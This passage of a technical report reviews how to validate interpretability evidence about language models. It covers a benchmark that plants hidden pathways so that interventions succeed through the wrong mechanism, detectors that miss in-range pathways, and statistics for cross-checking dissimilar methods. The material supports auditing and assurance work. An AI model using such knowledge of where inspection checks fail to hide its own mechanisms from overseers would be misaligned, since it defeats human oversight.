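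A planted unit measures how far the activity at a later layer extends in one chosen direction. It outputs zero unless the value passes a threshold slightly above the highest value on any benchmark sentence. If x is the activity and u is the direction, the output is

a = max(0, u·x - b), where b = (highest u·x on any benchmark sentence) + δ.

If the highest value is 4.0 and the margin δ is 0.3, the threshold is 4.3. The unit outputs 0 on every benchmark sentence, so the model's answers don't change. An intervention that raises the value to 5.0 makes the unit output 0.7, which makes the model favour some word. Liu and Chen set the unit's strength so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation of the natural values shifts the logit difference by about 3.

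Each modified model had 24 such units. Half used directions in which natural activity varies a lot, so an intervention could reach them by pushing further than usual in one of those directions. The rest used directions in which natural activity hardly varies.

To label an intervention, the researchers compare its result with the pathways on and off. If the logit difference is 2.0 in favour of "she" with the pathways on and -1.0 with them off, the model produced "she" only because of the pathways, and the intervention is a wrong-mechanism success. They also use a looser label, pathway-dominated, for interventions where the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference. If turning the pathways off reduces the difference from 2.0 to 0.8, the pathways supplied 1.2 of the 2.0, so the result is pathway-dominated even though the answer remains "she".

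The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the planted units send their output.

| Family | Where the output goes | What is abnormal when the pathway is active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | new units that act directly on the word scores | units that are otherwise always at zero become active |
| Hijack | one existing neuron | that neuron can leave its normal range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | some of those neurons can leave their normal ranges |
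| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its normal range | only the combination of values |

A checker could notice the first three by looking at one neuron at a time. Liu and Chen treat them as sanity checks and regard the in-range family as the informative test. Across 928 configurations, they ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS.

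### Distance from natural activations

The intuitive test is to measure how far the changed activation lies from natural ones and to distrust the result if the distance is large. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds such a test into a library for studying reward models, the networks that score a chat model's answers during training. The library records a component's activations on ordinary inputs and computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. It then gives each patched activation a its Mahalanobis distance,

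D = √[(a - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a - μ)],

which measures distance relative to how much natural activations vary in each direction. By default the library flags any activation with a distance above 2. If the patch changes the model's score by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, the library calls the divergence harmless, and otherwise pernicious. A reliability score gives the share of components without a pernicious flag, and the library warns the user if it falls below 0.7.

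A threshold of 2 may be too low for activations with many dimensions. In one dimension, about 5% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but the average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions. Activations in the two reward models Nadaf tested have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation would have a distance of about 64, the square root of 4,096, unless the software rescales it. A checker should first find out how many natural activations exceed the threshold.

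The rule also treats a large effect as a sign of trouble, even though correct claims often predict large effects. It never flags a patch whose activation lies close to natural ones. Nadaf presents the method as a partial mitigation.

Researchers also defend their results by showing that the altered activations stay close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise left activations in Gemma 3 almost parallel to the originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means exactly parallel), and describes this as well within natural variation. However, natural activations are so similar to one another that 90% of pairs had a similarity between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be lower than at least 90% of them.

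The paper also has a better argument. The interventions moved activations by similar amounts at several positions in the text, but changed the model's behaviour at only one of them. General damage to the model would not explain that pattern, though a hidden pathway that depends on that position still could.

Grant and colleagues propose a more elaborate test. They find the natural activations nearest to the changed one, fit a flat surface to them, and take the part of the changed activation that lies off the surface. They then add this part to many other natural activations. If the model's output hardly changes on any of them, they classify the divergence as harmless. They warn that the result is only approximate, especially where an intervention causes dormant changes.

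### Distance fails on the planted pathways

Liu and Chen scored these tests by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher, more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A test with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to give the genuine success the more suspicious score.

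The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across models and tasks, counting only interventions that produced the intended answer. The last three rows describe tests that examine later layers.

| Test | Pathways visible in single units | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Local PCA: distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
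| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| The same, after projection onto nearby natural activity | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

On the gender task, the first two distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family. A score of 0.21 means that the genuine success is further from natural activations in about 79% of pairs. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change.

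Reversing the rule and distrusting the closest activations would not be reliable either, because on the verb task the same distances were near chance in both Pythia models, at 0.47 to 0.62. Mahalanobis distance was above chance on GPT-2 but never on Qwen2.5-7B, so a checker could not assume that a threshold chosen on one model would work on another.

The distances look better if failed interventions are included. The nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at picking out pathway-dominated cases among all interventions. Most of the useful signal disappears among successful interventions, which are the only ones an assessor sees because developers don't offer failed ones as evidence. A toolmaker who included failures when evaluating a distance check might therefore conclude that it works when it would be of little use to an assessor.

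### Testing what the answer depends on

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts, sort them by the model's answer, and record the range of each later MLP neuron for each answer, leaving out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
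3. Run the intervention again, but force every later neuron into its normal range for that answer. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the corrected activity of the one before.
4. Measure how much of the support for the answer has disappeared.

The score is

HPC = max(0, s × (LD - LD_clamped)) / M,

where LD_clamped is the logit difference from the third step, s is +1 or -1 depending on the sign of LD, and M is the median size of the logit difference on ordinary prompts. An HPC of 1 therefore means that abnormal activity supplied as much support as the model typically has for an answer.

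For example, suppose M is 2.0 and the patch into "The man said that" gives a logit difference of 3.0 in favour of "she". On ordinary "she" prompts, one neuron stays between 0 and 1.2, but after the patch it reaches 4.0. The checker forces it back to 1.2, along with any other neurons that have left their ranges, and the logit difference falls to -1.0. The HPC is (3.0 - (-1.0)) / 2.0 = 2.0, so the answer depended on activity that doesn't occur when the model produces "she" on ordinary prompts. If the difference had fallen only to 2.9, the HPC would be 0.05.

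This procedure needs only the model and a set of ordinary prompts, with no examples of wrong-mechanism successes. It also ignores changes in the null space of the later layers, which don't affect any later neuron. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each test to catch 90% of the pernicious cases and counted how often it wrongly flagged harmless null-space changes. The distance tests flagged 93% to 100% of these changes, Grant and colleagues' test flagged 4%, and HPC flagged none.

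Only the second run shows whether unusual later activity affects the answer. Just measuring how unusual that activity looked gave scores between 0.57 and 0.94 on the families visible in single units, compared with 0.82 to 1.00 for HPC.

The checker's score also depends on which neurons it forces into range. A stricter version, which acts only on neurons that are almost always inactive for the given answer, scored 0.51 to 0.77 on the hijack and distributed families. The pathways in those families use neurons that are often active anyway.

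Liu and Chen caution readers about their high scores. In the silent family, a planted unit's normal range is exactly zero, so forcing the unit into that range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation they used to decide which successes were false. The other two visible families also have the property that HPC was designed to detect. The scores therefore show that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds in practice.

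The in-range family breaks the assumption because every neuron is already within its normal range, which leaves little to correct. HPC's score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. On GPT-2 it was 0.94 for verbs but 0.54 for gender.

Liu and Chen tried to detect abnormal combinations by adding a step before forcing neurons into range. They replaced each later layer's activity with the closest point on a flat surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural cases. This raised the scores on in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen2.5-7B's verb task. On the gender task, the scores reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, where just 6 of 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. The substitute activity may also be a combination that the model never produces, like the averaged activations in Grant and colleagues'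 three-unit circuit.

Even where HPC works well, a high score is a reason to investigate an intervention, not proof that it worked for the wrong reason. Suppose 5 of 100 successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism. A test with an AUROC of about 0.88 might catch 4 of them while also flagging 19 of the 95 genuine successes. Only 4 of the 23 flagged interventions would then have worked through the wrong mechanism.

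The exact numbers also vary with how the results are combined and from one run to the next. When Liu and Chen combined all GPT-2 gender interventions instead of averaging the scores of separate configurations, HPC's AUROC on the visible families dropped from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. When they repeated one configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 successes to 66 out of 853, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. An assessor should therefore ask for results from several runs.

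### When training finds the pathway

Nothing in the training of DAS favours the model's own mechanism over a hidden pathway that gives the same answers more easily.

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the gender task, the pathways in the three visible families dominated 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and family. In GPT-2 with silent pathways, DAS succeeded on 91% of the test examples, and the pathways dominated 90% of those successes. A developer who reported only the 91% success rate would seem to have found where the model stores gender.

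The researchers tested these directions on sentence pairs they had not used in training. Such a test does not reliably reveal a hidden pathway, because the pathway can work just as well on new sentences.

On the verb task, the pathway-dominated share varied by model. It was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Training relied less on in-range pathways, which dominated 6% to 25% of DAS successes on the gender task.

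Liu and Chen also trained DAS on unmodified models, then applied the learned directions to models containing the pathways, at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. In the Pythia models, pathways visible in single units still dominated 39% to 63% of the gender successes. A direction learned on a clean model can therefore trigger a hidden pathway if the checker applies it too strongly.

One possible remedy is to add a penalty to the search when it produces unnatural activity in later layers. This on-manifold penalty measures how far that activity is from the model's activity when it gives the target answer naturally. It differs from Grant and colleagues' counterfactual-latent loss, which compares activations at the point of intervention. On GPT-2's gender task, again with the visible families, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only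 from 94–98% to 87–89%, so the model's own computation could produce most of the predicted answers.

If a developer uses the penalty, natural-looking activity in later layers is not independent evidence, because the training optimised for it. Another kind of check has to confirm the result. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2, with interventions at one layer.

The penalty helped restricted DAS much less. Restricted DAS is not allowed to use the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. In the main experiments, Liu and Chen excluded the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If this exclusion removes all of the genuine signal, any remaining success must come from something else.

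Even so, restricted DAS succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples with visible pathways. The pathways dominated nearly all of those successes in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and at least 76% of them in the Pythia models. Adding the penalty in GPT-2 made restricted DAS succeed less often, but the pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes. Liu and Chen advise against trusting results from a restricted search, even with the penalty.

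### Interventions on unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not whether such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen looked for naturally occurring ones by applying HPC to unmodified models and counting the successful interventions that scored above 1. They added indirect object identification as a third task.

For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% for any model and task, and exactly zero in Qwen2.5-7B. This is reassuring about standard interventions, but only for pathways visible in single units. When the researchers applied the same cutoff to models with planted pathways, it flagged 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in the visible families and at most 2.6% of those in the in-range family.

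If 10% of a model's successes came from visible pathways like the planted ones, the check would flag at least 8% of all successes, far more than the 0.8% Liu and Chen found. If 10% came from in-range pathways, the check would flag at most about 0.26%, so their result doesn't rule that out.

Restricted DAS gave mixed results. It succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples on average in Pythia-6.9B when only the single most variable direction and the ordinary DAS direction were excluded. None of those 2,232 successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' position on the interpretability illusion.

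In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of the restricted successes on the verb task scored above 1 when one or four of the most variable directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively), as did 12% to 14% on the gender task. All of these came from interventions at the final word position in layer 20. Full patches and mean-difference patches at that position produced none, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes. The abnormal activity came from neurons that are often active but were pushed beyond their usual range, as in the hijack and distributed families.

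Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, nobody knows the right answer. Forcing neurons into range is itself an intervention and can trigger self-repair. The support that disappears in the second run may therefore differ from what the abnormal activity contributed.

The check has other limitations. It covers only MLP neurons at the final word position, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions, and it covered only about half of the later layers in the two largest models. The normal ranges came from the same sentence templates as the interventions, although a product will have to process far more varied text. The method also needs a choice between two known answers, so it is hard to apply to a long free-form reply. In a small comparison of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with its instruction-tuned version, almost no cases were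 above 1 in either, but the test did not use the chat format that people would use.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the benchmark or a reply to it. The first version of the preprint covered only GPT-2, and its main conclusions held when the same researchers added the three larger models. Until another group tests the method, a low HPC score is useful supporting evidence but not enough on its own to satisfy the condition of representative states.

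### What to report beside an intervention result

A developer who offers an intervention as evidence that the model uses a mechanism should give the assessor:

- the distance between changed and natural activations, with the same measure for untouched activations, and no claim that a small distance rules out a hidden pathway;
- the share of successes that depend on out-of-range activity in later layers, with the layers, positions and texts used to measure it;
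- the share of planted pathways that the same check catches in the same model, with in-range pathways counted separately;
- for a learned intervention, its training objective, any excluded directions, the strength of the swap, and the effect of patching the whole component;
- the number of successes behind each percentage, and how much the results vary between runs.

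## Cross-checking with a dissimilar interpretability method

A developer who found four heads by patching can't check them independently with more patching, but could use an interpretability method that works differently. If both methods identify the same heads, the assessor has more reason to believe the claim. The strength of this evidence depends on whether each method gives stable results and how likely the two are to make the same errors.

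### Repeatability within one method

A cross-check is only worth doing on a claim that holds when the tool's settings change. Suppose a circuit tool identifies early attention heads under one set of reasonable settings and late heads under another. A second method that identifies late heads would confirm one run and contradict the other, and the developer could show the assessor only the run that matched.

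*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often such claims hold up. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and tool would file compatible statements. The study is a single-author preprint from August 2026 and covers only GPT-2 small on indirect object identification.

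Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method, the kind of ablation, the metric and the way of corrupting prompts. Every option came from published code. One search method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest nothing passed the threshold for inclusion. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how widely the circuit was spread.

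The flip rate F is the share of pairs whose statements differ. If n_c of the N circuits lead to statement c, then

F = 1 - Σ n_c(n_c - 1) / (N(N - 1)).

For example, if six of ten analysts write "early layers" and four write "late layers", F = 1 - (30 + 12) / 90, or about 53%.

In the study, F, the share of circuit pairs with different statements, was 73.2%. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour comes from early layers and many components. The next, at 28.5%, was that it comes from late layers and few components. The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their connections in common. Fixing the metric lowered F more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the kind of ablation lowered it only to 70.1%, although ablation and prompt corruption together accounted for most of the variation in circuit size. A standards body would therefore do little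 to make the statements more consistent by fixing the choices that change the circuits most.

These figures partly reflect differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%. Such pairs make up about 18% of the total. Judging by the counts, about two thirds of the most common statements also came from circuits of 10,000 connections. Circuits of that size include almost a third of the model's connections, so they hardly locate anything.

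When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell, but 27.5% of pairs still led to different statements. Random circuits of the same sizes differed in 42.3% of pairs, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model.

One possible defence is that circuits with different parts may still perform the same computation. Mahale reports that Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) found this when they varied the inputs to a fixed task. Mahale tested the defence by comparing which examples each circuit got right. The circuits tended to have similar accuracy, but two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples on average, close to the roughly 59.7% expected by chance from their accuracy alone.

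Mahale proposes that an analyst should file a claim only if a large enough share of all defensible settings produce the same statement. The loosest version requires 80%, but the measured share was 41.1%. This is a useful test of stability, but a worthless method can still pass it. Random circuits of 1,000 or more connections touched every component, so they always produced the same statement and would have scored 100%.

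Before running either method in a cross-check, the developer should list the defensible settings and write the rule that turns an output into a claim. Mahale recommends that this rule be ordinary published code, because a language model would add its own variation.

### More than one valid explanation

Even if a method is perfectly repeatable, a network may have several explanations that meet the method's standards. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested every possible circuit in a small network that reports whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron.

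As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, but only up to four tasks. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer competing interpretations, but nobody can test every circuit in a language model to find out. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

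Two methods can disagree even though each has found an explanation that passes its own tests. They can also agree only because they share a bias. If both are biased toward small circuits, for instance, they may return the same one out of thousands that fit equally well.

The researchers acknowledge that this matters less to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If a developer claims only that disabling four heads removes the stereotype, a rival explanation doesn't weaken the claim as long as the stereotype does disappear. But if the developer wants to cancel tests on the grounds that the model uses those heads to choose pronouns, an equally good explanation that names other heads undermines the argument.

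### Separate teams, similar mistakes

DO-330's FAQ on common causes accepts either separate development or a dissimilar technical approach. Software engineers have studied both for decades, mostly by having several teams write the same program and counting how often the programs fail together.

In the best-known experiment, from 1986, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

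The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes came from the problem more than from the students' training. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from the two universities failed on the same inputs, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

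Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) suggests that the launch problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with OR, so a wrong value often has no effect unless the other conditions are all false. When they are, even unrelated errors in several programs become visible at the same time.

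In a neural network, a second attention head can compensate whenever the first is ablated. Any method that measures only the final answer will then miss the first head. Two such methods will both miss it, even if separate teams built them on different principles.

Bishop also reports that specifications caused many of the common faults in early experiments. In a German experiment on a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found. After acceptance testing, they made up 10 of the remaining 18, because testing had removed most of the others. In interpretability, the task definition, including the list of stereotyped occupations and the sentence templates, serves as the specification.

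Keeping teams apart can also make some errors harder to catch. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because this would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. Two interpretability teams who never talk may similarly use "stereotype" in different senses and so disagree only about words.

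### The arithmetic of joint error

Separate teams make similar mistakes because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a formula in 1985, which Littlewood and colleagues explain in their review. Applied to interpretability, let θ(x) be the probability that a competent team using a given method would get case x wrong. Suppose that two teams use the method and that, on any particular case, one team's error makes the other's no more likely. The probability that both are wrong on a randomly chosen case is then

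P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is never negative, so joint errors are at least as common as independence would suggest, and more common whenever difficulty varies.

Suppose each of two methods misses 10% of mechanisms. If every mechanism is equally hard to find, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. But suppose instead that a tenth of the mechanisms are hard, and each method misses those 82% of the time and the rest only 2% of the time. The average is still 10%, since 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10, but the joint rate becomes

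0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0676,

or about 6.8%. Once one method has missed a mechanism, the other will miss it about two times in three.

This matters a great deal for null results. Suppose 20% of models contain a stereotype mechanism, and neither tool ever reports one that isn't there. After one tool finds nothing, the probability that the model contains the mechanism is 2.4%. If a second tool with independent errors also finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.25%. But if both tools miss the mechanism in 6.8% of the models that contain it, the probability falls only to 1.7%. An assessor who assumed independence would then underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about seven.

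Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both wrong) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if one method's hard cases are easy for the other. When it is negative, joint errors are rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which presents this extension, notes that this is theoretically possible. The table applies the formula to two methods, with a tenth of all mechanisms hard for each and the same 82% and 2% miss rates as before.

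| Overlap between the two methods' hard cases | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| complete | 6.8% |
| half of the hard cases | 3.6% |
| none | 0.36% |

Each method's miss rate is 10% in every row, so an assessor who knows only these rates cannot tell which row applies.

The theory therefore favours a dissimilar approach over the other route in DO-330. Separate teams using the same method are in the first row at best. A different method can do better, but only if different cases are hard for it.

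### Evidence from two ways of finding faults

The closest parallel to using two interpretability methods is looking for faults in one program in two ways. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The analysis covered 27 students who searched for the faults by reading the code and 36 who searched by running tests.

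The testers and the readers struggled with different faults. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed another. The table shows the model's predicted share of faults remaining after two independent searches.

| Searches | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| code reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
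| testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| one of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| one of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, one search by each method beat two searches by the same method, even though testing was the weaker method. In the second program, the combination also did better than it would have if the two methods' misses were independent. However, no student used both methods, so the joint figures come from multiplying the two miss rates for each fault. Eight faults per program is also a small sample.

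The paper also proves that if repeating method A is exactly as effective as repeating method B, then using each once is always better than using either twice. A developer with time for two searches should therefore usually use a different method for the second.

It is hard to show by experiment that two interpretability methods fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show independent failure for software that has to be extremely reliable. The problem also appears at modest levels of reliability. If a developer tries both methods on 30 models with known mechanisms, there is a 74% chance of seeing no joint misses when the joint miss rate is 1%, and still a 12% chance when the rate is 6.8%.

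It can be easier to set an upper limit on joint errors. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* does this for a safety system with one channel that contains software and another that has only hardware. It uses the software's average failure rate and how much difficulty varies between cases for the hardware. A simple version would work for interpretability. If the tool misses 10% of mechanisms on average and the checker never misses more than 30% of any kind of mechanism, the two together miss at most 3%, provided that their errors on each case are independent. The developer then has to know the checker's highest miss rate for any kind of mechanism, which requires testing it on cases with known answers.

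### What interpretability methods have in common

Nobody seems to have measured the covariance between two interpretability methods, so for now an assessor has to judge it from what the methods share. The table covers two kinds of method besides probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. The first, attribution, estimates how much each part of the model contributed to an answer, either by using gradients, which give the effect of a very small change, or by drawing an attribution graph. The second uses a language model to describe activations in words, for example after it reads the texts on which a feature is active.

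| Method | Training data | Assumes that a concept is a direction | Labelling model | Final judging by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | the researcher's labelled examples | yes, if the probe is linear | none, unless a language model labelled the examples | often |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations from a large body of text | yes | often a language model | often, by steering or ablation |
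| Circuit found by patching | none, but the search uses matched prompts | no, if it patches whole components | usually none | always, and the search itself consists of interventions |
| Attribution | none for gradients; a large body of text for the transcoder behind a graph | yes for graphs; gradients assume that the effects of small changes scale up evenly | often a language model for graphs | often |
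| Description by a language model | the describing model's own training data, sometimes with example descriptions | depends on the design | the describing model itself | sometimes |

Some pairs of methods are more similar than their names suggest. An attribution graph and a sparse autoencoder both depend on a learned dictionary of directions, so both may miss a concept that the model does not store as a direction. Ranking connections by gradients is often a quick approximation to patching them, so agreement between the two mainly shows that the approximation was accurate.

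Two methods can also agree because the same language model gave both findings the same wrong label. Suppose a feature responds to female first names, but a language model labels it "gender stereotype". If the same model also chose the training examples for a stereotype probe, the probe may learn to detect female names too. Both methods would then wrongly indicate that the activation contains a stereotype.

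The last column is the easiest to overlook. A developer might find one direction with a probe and another with a sparse autoencoder, then test both with the same steering experiment and see the pronoun change each time. If steering pushes the model into an off-distribution state in which it is more likely to output "she", both confirmations are wrong for the same reason.

Of the pairs in the table, a probe and a circuit found by patching whole heads have the least in common. They also tend to make opposite errors. A probe often detects information that the model never uses, whereas ablating one head at a time often misses a head whose loss another head can compensate for. Bishop describes a similar case in a reactor protection program, where a fault in one version could only produce a wrong 1 and a fault in another could only produce a wrong 0, so the two were never wrong together. If a probe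 and an ablation both point to the same head, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

However, the probe and the patching experiment can check each other only if the developer uses both to answer the same question. For example, the developer could ask which of the model's 144 heads carry the stereotype from the occupation to the pronoun. The probe would run on each head's output at the word before the pronoun, and the patching experiment would replace the same outputs. The sentences used for the probe and those used for the patching experiment should also come from different authors.

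### Studies that compare methods

Research on facts in language models includes a well-known test of whether causal tracing and model editing agree. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, adds noise to the words that name the subject of a fact, then restores clean activations to see which layers bring back the right answer. Editing methods change the model's weights at a chosen layer so that the model gives a different answer. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best there.

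*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found almost no such relationship. The researchers first predicted the success of each edit from the choice of layer alone. Adding the tracing result for that layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the number of activations that tracing restores, made little difference.

The strongest of the few positive results came from a task called Fact Forcing, with editing done by ordinary further training. Tracing explained an additional 3% of the variation in that task, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. The researchers believe the relationship was closer because the editing problem in Fact Forcing uses the same noisy subject as tracing. Even this small agreement therefore seems to come from an input that the two methods shared.

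A layer can carry a fact even if another layer is a better place to change it, so the result does not show that tracing is wrong. But it does mean that a developer cannot use a successful edit to confirm a localisation claim, or a localisation claim to justify an edit. The developer who disabled four heads because a tool had located the stereotype there still has to test the edited model.

More recent work also reports conflicts between methods. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two earlier studies whose explanations of the same model on one algorithmic task both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. According to Mahale, Lan and colleagues (2026), two papers reached opposite conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct but not comparable.

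Mahale's experiment also compares six methods of searching for a circuit. Fixing the search method lowered the flip rate only from 73.2% to 70.2%, so most of the disagreement remained when analysts used the same method with different settings. The six methods are similar, so the result doesn't show how a probe would compare with a circuit. But it suggests that a developer who gets conflicting results from two methods should first check whether each method gives consistent results when its settings change.

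### How to treat agreement and disagreement

The developer should write down in advance what will count as agreement. Suppose each method picks out 4 of a model's 144 heads, and two heads are on both lists. Two random choices of four heads would overlap that much only about once in 290 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but both methods may favour heads that are active on any sentence. A better comparison is to run both methods on a different question about the same sentences, such as what makes the model choose "is" over "are". If the lists again share two heads, the first match is weak evidence about how the model handles gender.

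The developer should also report every method they tried. Suppose a claim is false, and each of four other methods independently has a 20% chance of supporting it by accident. The chance that at least one will support it is 1 - 0.8⁴, or 59%. An assessor who sees only the supporting result would not know that the other three methods might have contradicted the claim.

If two methods disagree, the assessor first needs to know whether they measured the same thing. When a probe finds a stereotype in an attention head and ablating the head shows no effect, both results may be right, because the head can hold information that the model does not use. The developer can then keep the narrower claim that the information is present, but needs new evidence for any broader claim.

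If the claims really are incompatible, at least one must be wrong, and neither should earn credit until the developer finds out which. A majority vote among three methods won't settle which claim is wrong if two of the methods use the same learned dictionary. The developer also can't keep the answer from the method with the better reputation, since neither method has been qualified.

The best way forward is to find a case where the two explanations predict different results. Suppose one method indicates that the four heads respond to an occupation's stereotype, and the other that they respond to word endings such as "-ess". "Nurse" and "librarian" have no such ending, so if patching in the heads' activations from these words still shifts the pronoun towards "she", and the shift is not an artifact of the patch, the second explanation is wrong.

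Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend judging rival explanations partly by how well they predict observations not used to build them. They also value simplicity, and prefer explanations that can't be adjusted without becoming less accurate or more complicated. Simplicity is a weaker guide in practice. It could not single out one explanation in the small networks studied in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, and the researchers ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

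Disagreement between the methods is useful because it shows that there is an error to find. Engineers using Pothon's arrangement of two code generators would likewise have to investigate every difference between the two versions.

### Behavioural tests as a more distant check

A behavioural test compares the model's answers with what the claim predicts, without examining its internals. It doesn't depend on a learned dictionary, the assumption that concepts are directions, or an intervention, so it avoids most of the shared causes in the table. It can still be wrong for other reasons, such as a badly chosen set of questions.

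The developer can test a claim about a mechanism by using it to predict the model's behavior on new inputs. If the four heads respond only to stereotypes, the pronoun should follow the stereotype for occupations not used in the search, and it should stay the same when the developer replaces "nurse" with a neutral synonym. Someone outside the interpretability team should write these tests, preferably without seeing the sentences the team used.

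Behaviour alone cannot support a claim that a model works in one particular way, because different explanations can predict the same answers. All 85 perfect circuits in the small network gave the right answer on every input, so no test of the network's answers could tell them apart.

Tests are also a slow way to rule out rare behaviour. For a system that responds to separate demands, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The tests must also resemble the system's actual use. A developer who claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 users will see a stereotyped answer would need about 4,600 typical requests without one.

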